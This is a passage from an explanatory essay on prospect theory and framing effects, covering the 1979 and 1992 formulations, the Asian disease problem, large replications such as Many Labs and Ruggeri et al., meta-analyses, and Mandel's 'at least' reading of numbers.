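# How well framing effects and prospect theory hold up, and what that means for training AI on human judgements

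## What prospect theory and framing effects claim

Prospect theory describes how people choose when the outcome of an option is uncertain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992, as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. A framing effect is a change in what people choose when only the wording of the options changes. In the most famous example, which Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981, changing a few words cut the share of respondents who chose the safe option from 72% to 22%. They explained that result with prospect theory, but the theory and the effect are separate claims. Wording could sway choices for reasons unrelated to the theory, and the theory could describe how people bet on lotteries well even if nobody responded to wording.

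Both claims now matter outside psychology and economics because developers train AI systems partly on human judgements, such as which of two answers is better. If those judgements are consistently biased, a system trained on them can learn the bias.

### Expected utility theory and the certainty effect

Under expected utility theory a person values each possible outcome, multiplies the value by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and chooses the option with the highest total:

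EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

Here the utility u(x) is what outcome x is worth to the person, which need not be proportional to the money. If each extra dollar matters slightly less than the last, the person will prefer a sure $50 to a 50% chance of $100, although both have an expected value (the average payout over many plays) of $50. The theory permits both this preference, called risk aversion, and the opposite one, called risk seeking.

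In standard applications of the theory, x stands for a person's total wealth after the outcome, so it cannot matter whether someone describes that outcome as a gain or a loss. The theory also weights each outcome by its actual probability, so a drop from 100% to 99% counts for no more than a drop from 11% to 10%.

People readily break the rule about probabilities. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) offered 77 people either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 78% of them took the sure money. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% of them chose the $45 gamble. One participant in ten played for real money. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Dividing both sides of an inequality by four cannot reverse it, so anyone for whom u(30) is greater than 0.8·u(45)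 must also prefer the 25% chance of $30. Tversky and Kahneman call this pattern the certainty effect. Cutting an outcome's probability by a given factor affects people's choices more when the outcome was certain than when it was only probable. The economist Maurice Allais had described it in 1953.

### Values and weights

Prospect theory keeps the general form of the sum but replaces both the utilities and the probabilities. It treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, and a value function v assigns each a subjective value. A decision weight w(p) replaces each probability p. In the original version, a gamble that pays x with probability p and y with probability q is worth w(p)·v(x) + w(q)·v(y).

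The value function flattens as outcomes move away from the reference point in either direction. The step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. This flattening favours a sure gain over a gamble, but a gamble over a sure loss, because a loss twice as large hurts less than twice as much. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion.

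The 1981 article showed both functions only as hypothetical curves. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote them as formulas and fitted them to data:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

An exponent of 1 would make value proportional to money, so 0.88 gives only a mild curve. The loss aversion coefficient, usually written lambda, means that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. If γ were 1, each weight would equal its probability. At 0.61, the weight is higher than the probability when the chance of a gain is below roughly one in three, and lower when it is above that. A 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186 and a 90% chance gets 0.712.

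The certainty effect follows from that bend. Lowering the chance of a gain from 100% to 80% cuts its weight from 1 to 0.61, a fall of 39%, while lowering it from 25% to 20% cuts its weight from 0.29 to 0.26, a fall of about 10%. Under the formula, a $45 prize has 1.43 times the value of a $30 prize. That difference is too small to offset the 39% fall but more than enough to offset the 10% fall, so the formulas reproduce both majority choices in the 1981 experiment.

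These widely used parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each completed three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. On each trial, a computer showed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then did the same with a finer set of seven amounts. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused as the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values exactly as much as the gamble. Individual answers were noisy, and when the same gamble was repeated in another session, the two certainty equivalents correlated at only 0.55 on average. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat fee by saying that paying people according to their choices had made little difference in comparable experiments. They claimed a reasonable fit for the weighting formula only between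 probabilities of 5% and 95%. They thought that people might greatly overweight a tiny chance or ignore it altogether when probabilities were closer to 0% or 100%.

The 1992 version also changed how the weights work. Transforming each probability separately causes trouble when a gamble has many outcomes. If a lottery had ten equally likely prizes, all slightly under $25, and each 10% chance carried a weight of 0.186, the weights would sum to 1.86 and the lottery would be valued above a sure $25, which is more than any ticket pays. The revised theory instead ranks the outcomes. The best gain gets the weight of its own probability, and each lower gain gets the weight of doing at least that well minus the weight of doing better. In a lottery with only gains, the weights then sum to exactly 1. For losses, the procedure starts from the worst outcome. The drawback, acknowledged in the article,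 is that the new version cannot account for cases in which people choose a plainly inferior option because the presentation hides its inferiority.

### Where loss aversion enters

A game from the 1992 article shows what lambda does. A player rolls a die, receives the number in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. On average the player gains 50 cents a roll. With the median parameters, the possible gains add up to 1.64 units of value and the possible losses to 1.37 before loss aversion. Multiplying the losses by the median lambda of 2.25 brings the total to −1.44, so a person with these parameters refuses a favourable game. If lambda were 1, meaning no loss aversion, the total would be +0.27 and the person would play.

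The students' answers to mixed gambles support the same conclusion. The median prize they required to accept an even chance of losing $100 was $202, and for a possible loss of $50 it was $101. Tversky and Kahneman then shifted two such problems upwards so that every outcome was a gain. For each dollar taken off the smallest gain, the students now required only $0.97 in one problem and $1.35 in the other to be added to the largest, rather than about $2. This is good evidence, within this small sample, that people treat losses differently from reductions in gains.

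The ratio of gain to loss that people ask for depends on the exponent and the weights as well as lambda, so a lambda of 2.25 does not mean that people want a gain 2.25 times the possible loss. In the full formula, the median parameters imply that the student should want about $274 to risk losing $100, well above the $202 that the students gave. Later estimates of lambda vary a good deal, partly for similar reasons.

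### The fourfold pattern

For gambles that contain only gains or only losses, a person's attitude to risk depends on both the curvature of the value function and the probability weights. For a 10% chance of $25, the formula gives the prize a value of 25^0.88, or 16.99, and the weight of 0.186 reduces this to 3.17. The sure amount with that value, called the certainty equivalent, is about $3.70. The gamble's expected value is $2.50, so a person with these parameters would pay more for it than it returns on average. For a 90% chance of $25, the certainty equivalent is about $17 and the expected value is $22.50, so the same person is risk averse. Repeating the calculation for losses gives four cases in total.

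| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of $25 | worth $3.70 (expected value $2.50): risk seeking | worth $17.00 (expected value $22.50): risk averse |
| Loss of $25 | as bad as losing $3.34 (expected loss $2.50): risk averse | as bad as losing $18.71 (expected loss $22.50): risk seeking |

This is the fourfold pattern, which Tversky and Kahneman regarded as the most distinctive implication of their theory. The top left cell describes someone buying a lottery ticket, and the bottom left describes someone buying insurance. In their data, 78% of choices were risk seeking when the chance of a gain was 10% or less, and 88% were risk averse when it was 50% or more. For losses, 80% of choices were risk averse at the low probabilities and 87% were risk seeking at the high ones. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. The students' median valuation of a 5% chance of $100 was $14,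 nearly three times its expected value. The article also describes a study by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, who found similar overvaluation of 5% chances among students in Beijing who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session, so small stakes do not seem to explain the overvaluation.

The right-hand column by itself shows reflection, the reversal of attitudes to risk when gains become losses. In the 1981 article, 84% of 150 people took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 87% of the same people took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another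 86 people the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

The theory's standard parameters correctly predict the direction of the choice for losses in that example, but not for gains. With the 1992 medians, a 25% chance of $1,000 is worth about $246, so a typical person should lean very slightly towards the gamble that 84% turned down. A researcher can remove the mismatch by assuming a stronger curve for that sample, so a report that prospect theory "fits" may partly reflect the freedom to adjust its parameters.

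### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration of a framing effect, called the Asian disease problem, applies the same ideas to lives. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia filled in short questionnaires in class. They were all asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease from Asia that would probably kill 600 people, and that there were two programmes to combat it, with exactly known consequences. One group read the consequences described as lives saved, the other as deaths.

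| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that no one will: chosen by 28% |
| Loss frame (155 people) | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will: chosen by 78% |

If 600 people are at risk, saving 200 and letting 400 die are the same outcome, and the two gambles match in the same way. Expected utility theory can accommodate either majority alone because, as Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, one can always find a utility function that favours the sure option, or one that favours the gamble. But no single utility function over the number of survivors can produce both majorities. Together, the results therefore violate description invariance, the requirement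 that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. Most decision researchers have treated this requirement as beyond question, but McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, arguing that people may have no settled preference to violate and that a speaker's choice of words can carry information.

In prospect theory the wording moves the reference point. "Saved" invites the reader to start from 600 deaths and count upwards; "die" invites a start from no deaths and a count downwards. The rest is arithmetic. In the gain frame the comparison is:

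Sure option: 200^0.88

Gamble: 0.336 · 600^0.88

Gamble ÷ sure option = 0.336 · 3^0.88 ≈ 0.88

The gamble is worth only 0.88 of the sure gain, so the sure option wins. In the loss frame:

Sure option: −2.25 · 400^0.88

Gamble: −2.25 · 0.564 · 600^0.88

Gamble ÷ sure option = 0.564 · 1.5^0.88 ≈ 0.81

The gamble weighs only 0.81 as heavily as the sure loss. The less painful option wins again, and this time it is the gamble.

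Lambda affects a choice only when the comparison includes both gains and losses, as in the die game, so it has no effect on either result in the disease problem. It does not enter the gain frame, and in the loss frame it multiplies both options and cancels out. A person with a lambda of 1 would reverse in the same way as a person with a lambda of 10. A successful replication of the disease problem therefore does not support loss aversion, and the problem's result is compatible with a low estimate of lambda. This is easy to overlook, and Kühberger, for example, includes riskier decisions under losses in his definition of loss aversion, although the theory attributes those decisions to curvature and weighting.

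Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to the S-shaped value function together with the underweighting of moderate and high probabilities. With the 1992 estimates, curvature produces the whole preference for the sure option in the gain frame, because the weighting curve for gains crosses the diagonal almost exactly at one third, which gets a weight of 0.336. In the loss frame, most of the effect comes from weighting a two-thirds chance as 0.564. Curvature alone would still leave the gamble 0.95 times as bad as the sure loss.

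The calculation also depends on assumptions outside the formulas. It applies parameters from students' choices between sums of money to students' choices between numbers of deaths. It predicts which option one typical person would prefer, but the result is a pair of percentages. Getting from values to percentages requires a choice model, an assumed rule that links what a person values to the answers the person gives. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that readers adopt the reference point the wording suggests. Prospect theory has a framing stage, in which a person forms a picture of the options, and a valuation stage, in which the formulas apply. Tversky and Kahneman conceded in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available". The formulas can therefore show why a shift of reference point would reverse the choice, but not that such a shift took place.

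### Other kinds of framing

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where the options include a gamble and the wording presents outcomes as gains or as losses. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguished this from attribute framing and goal framing, because researchers had been comparing results from tasks with little in common.

In attribute framing, people rate a single thing after reading a positive or negative description of one of its features. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a new treatment for a rare disease. One group reads that 85% of patients survive at least five years, another reads that 15% die within five years, and people who read the survival figure typically rate the treatment higher. They don't choose between a sure thing and a gamble, so prospect theory's account of risk doesn't apply. The more common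 explanation is that a positive label brings positive associations to mind.

Goal framing concerns the consequences of acting or failing to act. A hypothetical screening leaflet might say that people who attend improve their chance of catching a tumour early, or that people who stay away give up that chance. Loss aversion would be relevant here, on the reasoning that a threatened loss should persuade more strongly than a promised gain of the same size.

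Political scientists often use "framing" even more broadly, to mean stressing one side of an issue, such as describing aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a burden on the budget. Those descriptions are not equivalent, so description invariance does not apply to them. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for another, even when both studies have "framing" in their titles.

### Size and replication

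The 1981 effect is the gap between 72% and 22%, or 50 percentage points. With groups of about 150 people, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies) runs from roughly 40 to 60 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody in the study visibly contradicted themselves. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the respondents would have answered differently under the other wording.

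Results measured in ratings, prices or other scales cannot be expressed as a gap in percentage points, so researchers convert them to a common unit such as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within the groups vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the disease problem, if the sure option is scored as 1 and the gamble as 0, the averages differ by 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so d is roughly 1.2. Other ways of converting percentages give slightly different values, so small discrepancies between published figures for the same experiment mean little.

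A direct replication repeats a study with the original materials and methods, as closely as possible. Other replications change something on purpose. For example, *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) kept the structure of the disease problem but moved it into the COVID-19 pandemic, with 600 deaths a week in the respondent's own state. Gaines argues that an exact copy is often not the best test, because the same words mean something else to people in another time and place. That is a fair point, but a different result from an altered study is harder to interpret, because the effect may be fragile or the alteration may have removed whatever caused it. The second explanation is less likely when a direct replication fails, and some direct replications have had thousands of participants.

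Each of the findings above raises three separate questions, which are whether the effect recurs, how large it is, and whether prospect theory explains it. Suppose a new study finds a gap of 25 percentage points between the two wordings of the disease problem. The effect would have recurred at half its original size, but the study would not have shown that curved values and distorted probabilities produced it. Any theory in which readers recoil from the certainty that "400 people will die" would predict a shift in the same direction.

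## Repeating the original problems: results and effect sizes

Researchers have repeated most of the problems behind prospect theory, and the best-known framing problems, with far larger samples than the originals. The effects usually recur but are smaller, often by about half. In some cases choices still shift in the expected direction, but not enough to change which option the majority prefers.

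### Two 1981 problems in many laboratories

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave the disease problem to 36 separate samples as part of Many Labs 1, a project that tested 13 findings on 6,344 people. Twenty-five samples came from the United States and 11 from other countries, and 27 took part in a laboratory and nine online. The team dropped the word "Asian" from the problem and replaced the United States with the country where each sample was located.

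Among the 6,271 people who answered the problem in Many Labs 1, d was 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67. This is about half the original effect, which Klein and colleagues put at 1.13. Kühberger translates a d of 0.60 into choice rates of 36% and 64%, a gap of 28 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original. The confidence interval runs from 47% to 59% of the original effect. Gaines gives this range as 53% to 67%, but those figures are the limits of d itself.

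The difference was significant in 86% of the samples, and no sample showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Some non-significant results were to be expected, because the median sample had about 100 people, and at that size a true gap of 28 points will fall short of significance nearly one time in five. The effect varied between samples no more than chance would produce, and it did not detectably depend on whether people were American or took part online. The same procedure did not confirm every finding, since the effects of glimpsing a flag or banknotes on political attitudes were almost exactly zero.

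Sampling error does not easily explain the drop from 1.13 to 0.60, since the 95% interval around the original runs from 0.89 to 1.37. Perhaps students in 1981 responded more strongly, or perhaps Tversky and Kahneman chose to publish a problem that had worked especially well. The repetition cannot show whether either explanation is right. The 0.60 figure is better for predicting what a new group of people will do.

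*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated another problem from the 1981 article, one that involves no risk. A shopper is about to buy a $15 item and a $125 item, and learns that another branch 20 minutes away sells one of them for $5 less. In the original, 68% of people said they would make the trip when the saving was on the $15 item, but only 29% when it was on the $125 item. The trip, the saving and the total bill are the same in both cases. Prospect theory can explain the difference if people think of the saving as a change in the price of one item, because the value function flattens as amounts grow, so $5 off $15 feels like more than $5 off $125.

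For the repetition, Klein and colleagues updated the prices, changed the goods to a ceramic vase and a wall hanging, and collected answers from 7,228 people. This time 49% would travel for the cheap item and 32% for the expensive one, a d of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.45). The gap fell from 39 percentage points to 17, and travelling for the cheap item was no longer the majority choice. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of travelling in the two versions, fell from 4.96 to 2.06. Even so, this finding replicated better than most of the others in the project. Only 15 of the 28 findings in Many Labs 2 produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the median d fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15.

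### Versions for the pandemic and for professionals

Several groups repeated the disease problem in 2020, when COVID-19 had made it much less hypothetical. That September and October, Gaines put his version to 1,000 respondents in the Cooperative Election Study, a large online survey of Americans. He asked them to suppose that they were in charge of their state's pandemic policy and that, according to a scientific report, ending all remaining restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. They could instead choose between two ways to relax the rules without ending them, which would help the economy more slowly. In one version the first option would save 200 of the 600 people, in another it would result in 400 deaths, and both numbers appeared in a third. The second option was a gamble with the original probabilities of one third and two thirds.

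The wording made little difference. The share choosing the sure option was about 5 points higher in the gain version than in the loss version (p = 0.23). These figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 13 points, which excludes the 28 points of Many Labs 1, so a small sample does not explain the failure to find an effect that large. Gaines also calculated a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, and it favoured "no difference" by about three to one. People chose the sure option most often in the version with both numbers, although any account based on gains and losses would predict a share between those of the other two versions.

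Some of the changes could have weakened the effect. The gain version repeated the number 600, which Gaines says he did by accident, and this makes it easier to see that 400 people would not be saved. He doubts that this explains the result, because the answers to the loss version differed most from the original results. Respondents may also have brought to the question opinions about lockdowns and the economy, which nobody could have had about an invented disease.

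Gaines had wondered whether a real emergency would make people think harder and respond less to wording. His subgroup results weakly suggest the opposite. Among the 134 people who knew someone who had died of COVID, 66% chose the sure option in the gain version and 46% in the loss version. Among the 353 who knew nobody who had died, the figures were 54% and 48%. The 20-point gap in the first group was not significant (p was about 0.13), but this is unsurprising with 134 people spread over three versions. Among respondents who said they had lost sleep worrying about the pandemic, the gap was about 14 points. Among those who had not, the sure option was 3 points more popular in the loss version, the reverse of the usual framing effect.

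Gaines then compared his result with 11 other estimates, from six articles on repetitions run in 2020. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs 1 estimate, and it made little difference whether the text named COVID or an unspecified disease. There was some hint that effects were larger early in the pandemic, although the one study with two well-separated waves found no change between them. Gaines acknowledges that his own result is the unusual one. In 2022, Im and Chen analysed data from over 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of 0.61 on Cohen's h, a scale similar to d, which corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points. These data, which Kühberger includes in his review, also support the higher estimates.

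The published record can look more consistent than this. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications, and its entry for Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article lists four, all successful. The list omits Gaines and includes a study of whether people value a piece of information more once they own it, which is not one of the original problems. The other three are the two Many Labs projects and a pandemic study by Otterbring and colleagues, who found the framing effect with real and hypothetical diseases. Heilman and Miclea list older failures to replicate it, by Fagley and Miller in 1987, Takemura in 1992 and 1993, and Mandel in 2001.

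Most of the people in these studies were students or members of the public, who do not make such decisions for a living. Mayiwar, in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports four preregistered experiments (with plans recorded before data collection) on 1,337 people in total. The participants were financial advisers at a large trade union, leaders in a local government organisation, leaders at a large hospital, and a general sample of employees and leaders. In the first three experiments, the problem matched the participants' line of work. People took more risks under the loss wording in all four experiments, and whether they were choosing for themselves or for someone else made no consistent difference. Professional experience therefore does not seem to remove the effect, at least for problems on paper.

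### Why averages across studies are lower

In 1998 Kühberger published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that covered 230 effect sizes from 136 studies with about 30,000 participants. The average d was 0.31, about half the Many Labs 1 figure. The two figures are compatible because Many Labs 1 tested only the disease problem, while the 1998 average covers choices about health, business, gambling and social matters. The studies in the meta-analysis also differed in how they made one option riskier than the other, and in some of them the same person saw both wordings and could notice that they matched. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reviewed this literature again and found average effects between 0.16 and 0.91, depending on features like these. An average across such varied tasks depends on which ones researchers chose, so it is a poor predictor of the effect in the disease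 problem. Results from the disease problem are also a poor guide to choices that look quite different.

The average effect is larger when only studies that closely resemble the disease problem are included. In another meta-analysis, from 1999, Kühberger and his co-authors combined more than 40 such studies and found that 63% of people chose the sure option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss, a gap of 22 points. In *Accelerating psychological science with metastudies*, DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues varied many features of the problem at once, including the subject (human lives, animals, crops or money), the size of the outcomes, the probabilities and the order of the options. The gap averaged about 26 points and persisted across almost all the variations.

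| Problem | Gap between versions | d |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, original (Tversky and Kahneman) | 50 points | 1.13 |
| Disease problem, 36 samples (Klein and colleagues, Many Labs 1) | about 28 points | 0.60 |
| Disease problem, 49 countries (Im and Chen) | about 30 points | 0.61 (Cohen's h) |
| Similar problems, 1999 meta-analysis (Kühberger) | 22 points | about 0.45 |
| Systematically varied problems (DeKay and colleagues) | about 26 points | about 0.5 |
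| COVID version (Gaines) | about 5 points | about 0.1 |
| Trip to another shop, original (Tversky and Kahneman) | 39 points | about 0.9 |
| Trip to another shop, repeated (Klein and colleagues, Many Labs 2) | 17 points | 0.40 |

(The values of d marked "about" are conversions from percentages or odds ratios.)

Publication bias could distort the meta-analyses, because journals have tended to prefer significant results. Steiger and Kühberger therefore reanalysed the 1998 data with p-curve, a method that uses only the significant p-values. If there is no effect, these should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and the larger the effect, the more they bunch towards zero. Their distribution gives an estimate of the effect that does not depend on unpublished failures. Steiger and Kühberger estimated an effect of 0.52, higher than the uncorrected 0.31, and Kühberger takes the increase to mean that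 framing research has no publication bias.

That inference seems too strong. Tasks with large effects reach significance more often, so a method that discards every non-significant result also discards many tasks on which framing has little effect. It would give an average above 0.31 even if journals published everything. Many Labs 1 is better evidence that publication bias did not create the effect, because the project reported every sample and still found 0.60.

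Meta-analyses of other kinds of framing have found effects of very different sizes. For moral judgements, McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of d = 0.50 when different people saw each wording, and some evidence of publication bias. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food in which a positive description clearly improved people's attitudes (0.82) but barely changed their intentions (0.05). For goal framing, he reports average effects of only about 0.10.

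### The 1979 problems in 19 countries

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory on choices between lotteries, which neither Many Labs project repeated. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 problems from the 1979 article to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They left out two problems about holidays in Europe and a long one about insurance. All participants answered online over 15 days in July and August 2019. About three quarters were volunteers recruited through social media, email lists and personal contacts, and the rest came from a paid online panel. Two thirds had a university education. The money was hypothetical, as in 1979, and the team scaled the amounts to local incomes. A prize of 2,000 Israeli pounds in the original, two thirds of a typical household's monthly income at the time, became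 $4,000 for Americans.

Ruggeri and colleagues counted a problem as replicated if the split between its two options differed significantly from 50:50, in the same direction as in 1979. They required a p-value below 0.001 for the pooled data and below 0.05 within a single country. The 1979 article's argument depends mainly on comparisons between problems, so they also tested 13 pairs, which they call theoretical contrasts. A contrast replicated if people's choices differed significantly between the two problems, again in the original direction.

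One contrast resembles the disease problem but uses money. In the first problem, participants imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between gaining another 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another 1,000. In the second, they imagine receiving 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both problems, the choice is between ending with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. This contrast replicated in all 19 countries.

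In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 problems (94%) and 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated. On one of those 16 problems, people had no significant preference in either 1979 or 2019. Without it, 15 of 16 problems replicated, which is also 94%.

The contrast that did not replicate tests reflection, the reversal of people's preferences when gains become losses. In one problem, people choose between a 20% chance of winning 4,000 and a 25% chance of winning 3,000. In the other, the prizes become losses of the same size. In 1979, 65% of people chose the 20% chance when the outcomes were gains, and 42% chose it when they were losses. In 2019, 51% chose it in both problems. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that this does not count against reflection, because people who are indifferent between two gains have no preference to reverse.

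That is reasonable, but the lottery for gains is also one of the two problems that test the certainty effect. The other is a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and the lottery divides both probabilities by four. The effect replicated, in that people chose the 4,000 significantly more often when neither option was certain. But in 2019 they split evenly between the two lottery options, whereas in 1979 a clear majority chose the larger prize.

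Reflection was the least reliable pattern in other problems too. Ten of the 13 contrasts replicated in every country, and the three exceptions all tested reflection. The pair above replicated in only 16% of the countries. A pair comparing a 0.1% chance of 6,000 with a 0.2% chance of 3,000 replicated in 84%, and one comparing a 0.1% chance of 5,000 with a sure 5 replicated in 63%. This last pair is the lottery-and-insurance half of the fourfold pattern. It held in the pooled data, but is less likely to appear in a particular country than the headline figure of 94% suggests.

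Results varied more between problems than between countries. The share of problems that replicated ranged from 69% in Chile to 94% in the United Kingdom, and the share of contrasts from 77% in Chile and Bulgaria to 100% in Australia, mainland China and Hong Kong. National income did not explain these differences. Recruitment may matter as well as location, since all 13 contrasts replicated among the directly recruited volunteers, while the paid participants showed the opposite of the expected pattern on the contrast that failed. The mix of volunteers and paid participants varied between countries, so the team could not easily separate the effects of recruitment and location.

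Within individual countries, 81% of the possible results replicated, and 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. A third of the participants said they had heard of loss aversion, but this had little connection with their choices, so familiarity with the theory does not explain much of why the effects were smaller. The 1979 samples had only 64 to 141 people per problem, and Ruggeri and colleagues accept that the original estimates may have been too high.

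Every participant in the new study also answered every problem, whereas no participant in 1979 saw them all. Seeing both problems in a contrasting pair might lead people to make their answers consistent, which would shrink the effects. The team randomised the order of the problems and found no sign of fatigue, but left the influence of one problem on the next to a later study.

This design has the benefit of showing how individuals answered each pair. Ruggeri and colleagues report that prospect theory could account for 91% of these choices and expected utility theory for 44%. Prospect theory could not have scored lower than expected utility theory, because the team counted any pattern that fits the latter as fitting some version of prospect theory too. The 47% of choices that prospect theory allows and expected utility theory rules out are more informative than either total.

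Participants most commonly gave five such answers over the 13 contrasts. In an earlier replication by Millroth and colleagues, in one country and with mostly less numerate participants, the most common number was two, and nobody showed all nine patterns tested. The majorities in the 1979 article therefore describe groups better than individuals. Someone who shows the certainty effect on one problem may well choose as expected utility theory predicts on the next.

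### What a successful repetition confirms

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the empirical foundations of prospect theory "replicate beyond any reasonable thresholds". This is mostly fair as a description of how groups answer these questions, though there is some doubt about the reflection effect. The replication does not show that the theory explains the answers, and the team say that their findings do not establish prospect theory as a fact.

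In a test of a single problem, a significant departure from 50:50 can be compatible with both expected utility theory and prospect theory, because expected utility theory can accommodate a majority for either option. Kühberger points out that the outcome of such tests depends on which theory the researcher starts by assuming. Prospect theory with one set of parameters for everybody predicts that all respondents will choose the sure gain in the disease problem. About three quarters do, which is significantly different from both 50% and 100%. The test against 50% appears to refute expected utility theory, and the test against 100% would refute prospect theory. Neither theory comes with a choice model that predicts how many exceptions to expect.

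Contrasts between problems are better evidence, because they can show patterns that no single utility function allows. But they may not settle whether prospect theory holds. Kühberger imagines an experiment in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure option under the gain wording and 3 of 30 choose it under the loss wording. The difference is significant and in the predicted direction, yet two thirds of the people gambled over gains, where the theory predicts caution. The result is a success if the wording only has to shift choices, but a failure if it has to reverse the majority's preference. Most of the large repetitions tested for a shift.

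It is more useful to test a prediction that other explanations do not share. At low probabilities, the fourfold pattern is the opposite of the usual framing effect. Kühberger and his co-authors looked for this reversal in their 1999 meta-analysis and found no sign of it. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because in a problem built like the disease problem, a 10% chance that all 600 people will be saved is also a 90% chance that all 600 will die. With the 1992 parameters, the theory predicts that a typical person will choose the gamble under both wordings, so the framing effect should disappear rather than reverse. In 2023, Huizenga and colleagues compared four explanations of framing as formal models. According to Kühberger, a hybrid of several explanations fitted most people best.

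None of these repetitions tests loss aversion in risky choices, because neither the 1979 lottery problems nor the disease problem offers a gamble with both a possible gain and a possible loss. The results therefore give no evidence of loss aversion, although Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that theirs support some of its principles "by default".

The choices were also almost all hypothetical. This may not matter much for lotteries, since Ruggeri and colleagues cite several studies, including one of their own, in which people answered similarly whether the money was real or imaginary. The disease problem can't be checked this way. Gaines notes that even his respondents, who answered during a pandemic, had no power over the policy they were choosing. He suggests studying how the public reacted when officials defended actual COVID policies in terms of lives saved or lives lost, but expects this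 to be difficult because officials used the two descriptions haphazardly.

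## What happens when the wording of the options changes

The disease problem shows an inconsistency only if its two versions describe the same options. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome if exactly 600 people are at risk and both numbers are exact. But the gain version leaves out what happens to the other 400 people, and the loss version leaves out what happens to the other 200. Each outcome of the gamble, by contrast, covers all 600.

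Some researchers have concluded from this gap that most respondents are not being inconsistent. Others have used it to test explanations of framing by adding or removing parts of the text and seeing how choices change.

### "200" or "at least 200"

In everyday speech, a number is often a minimum. A parent who says a child needs two pencils for school will not object to three. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many people read the disease problem this way. If "200" saved means "at least 200", the sure option saves between 200 and 600 people. If "400" dead means "at least 400", the sure option saves at most 200. The gamble saves 200 on average in both versions. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should therefore take the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. This is the usual framing effect, but it would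 not violate description invariance, because the two sure options would mean different things to that person.

Mandel tested the idea in experiments published in 2014. In one, participants chose between two plans for 600 people in a war-torn region, then said what they had taken the number in the sure option to mean. 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among people who answered "at least". For other participants, Mandel completed the sure option to read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", or the equivalent with deaths. Only 24% of this group answered "at least", and the framing effect disappeared when both options were complete.

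This result is less conclusive than it looks, because participants explained what the number meant after they had chosen, and some may have picked the meaning that justified their choice. People who had accepted the sure gain or refused the sure loss would then tend to answer "at least", which by itself would concentrate the framing effect among those who gave that answer.

A more direct test is to put "exactly" in front of the number. With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the sure option in the gain version and 26% in the loss version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 percentage points to 16. But each group had only about 38 people, and the 95% interval around the smaller gap runs from roughly −6 to 38 points, so adding "exactly" may have eliminated the framing effect or not reduced it at all.

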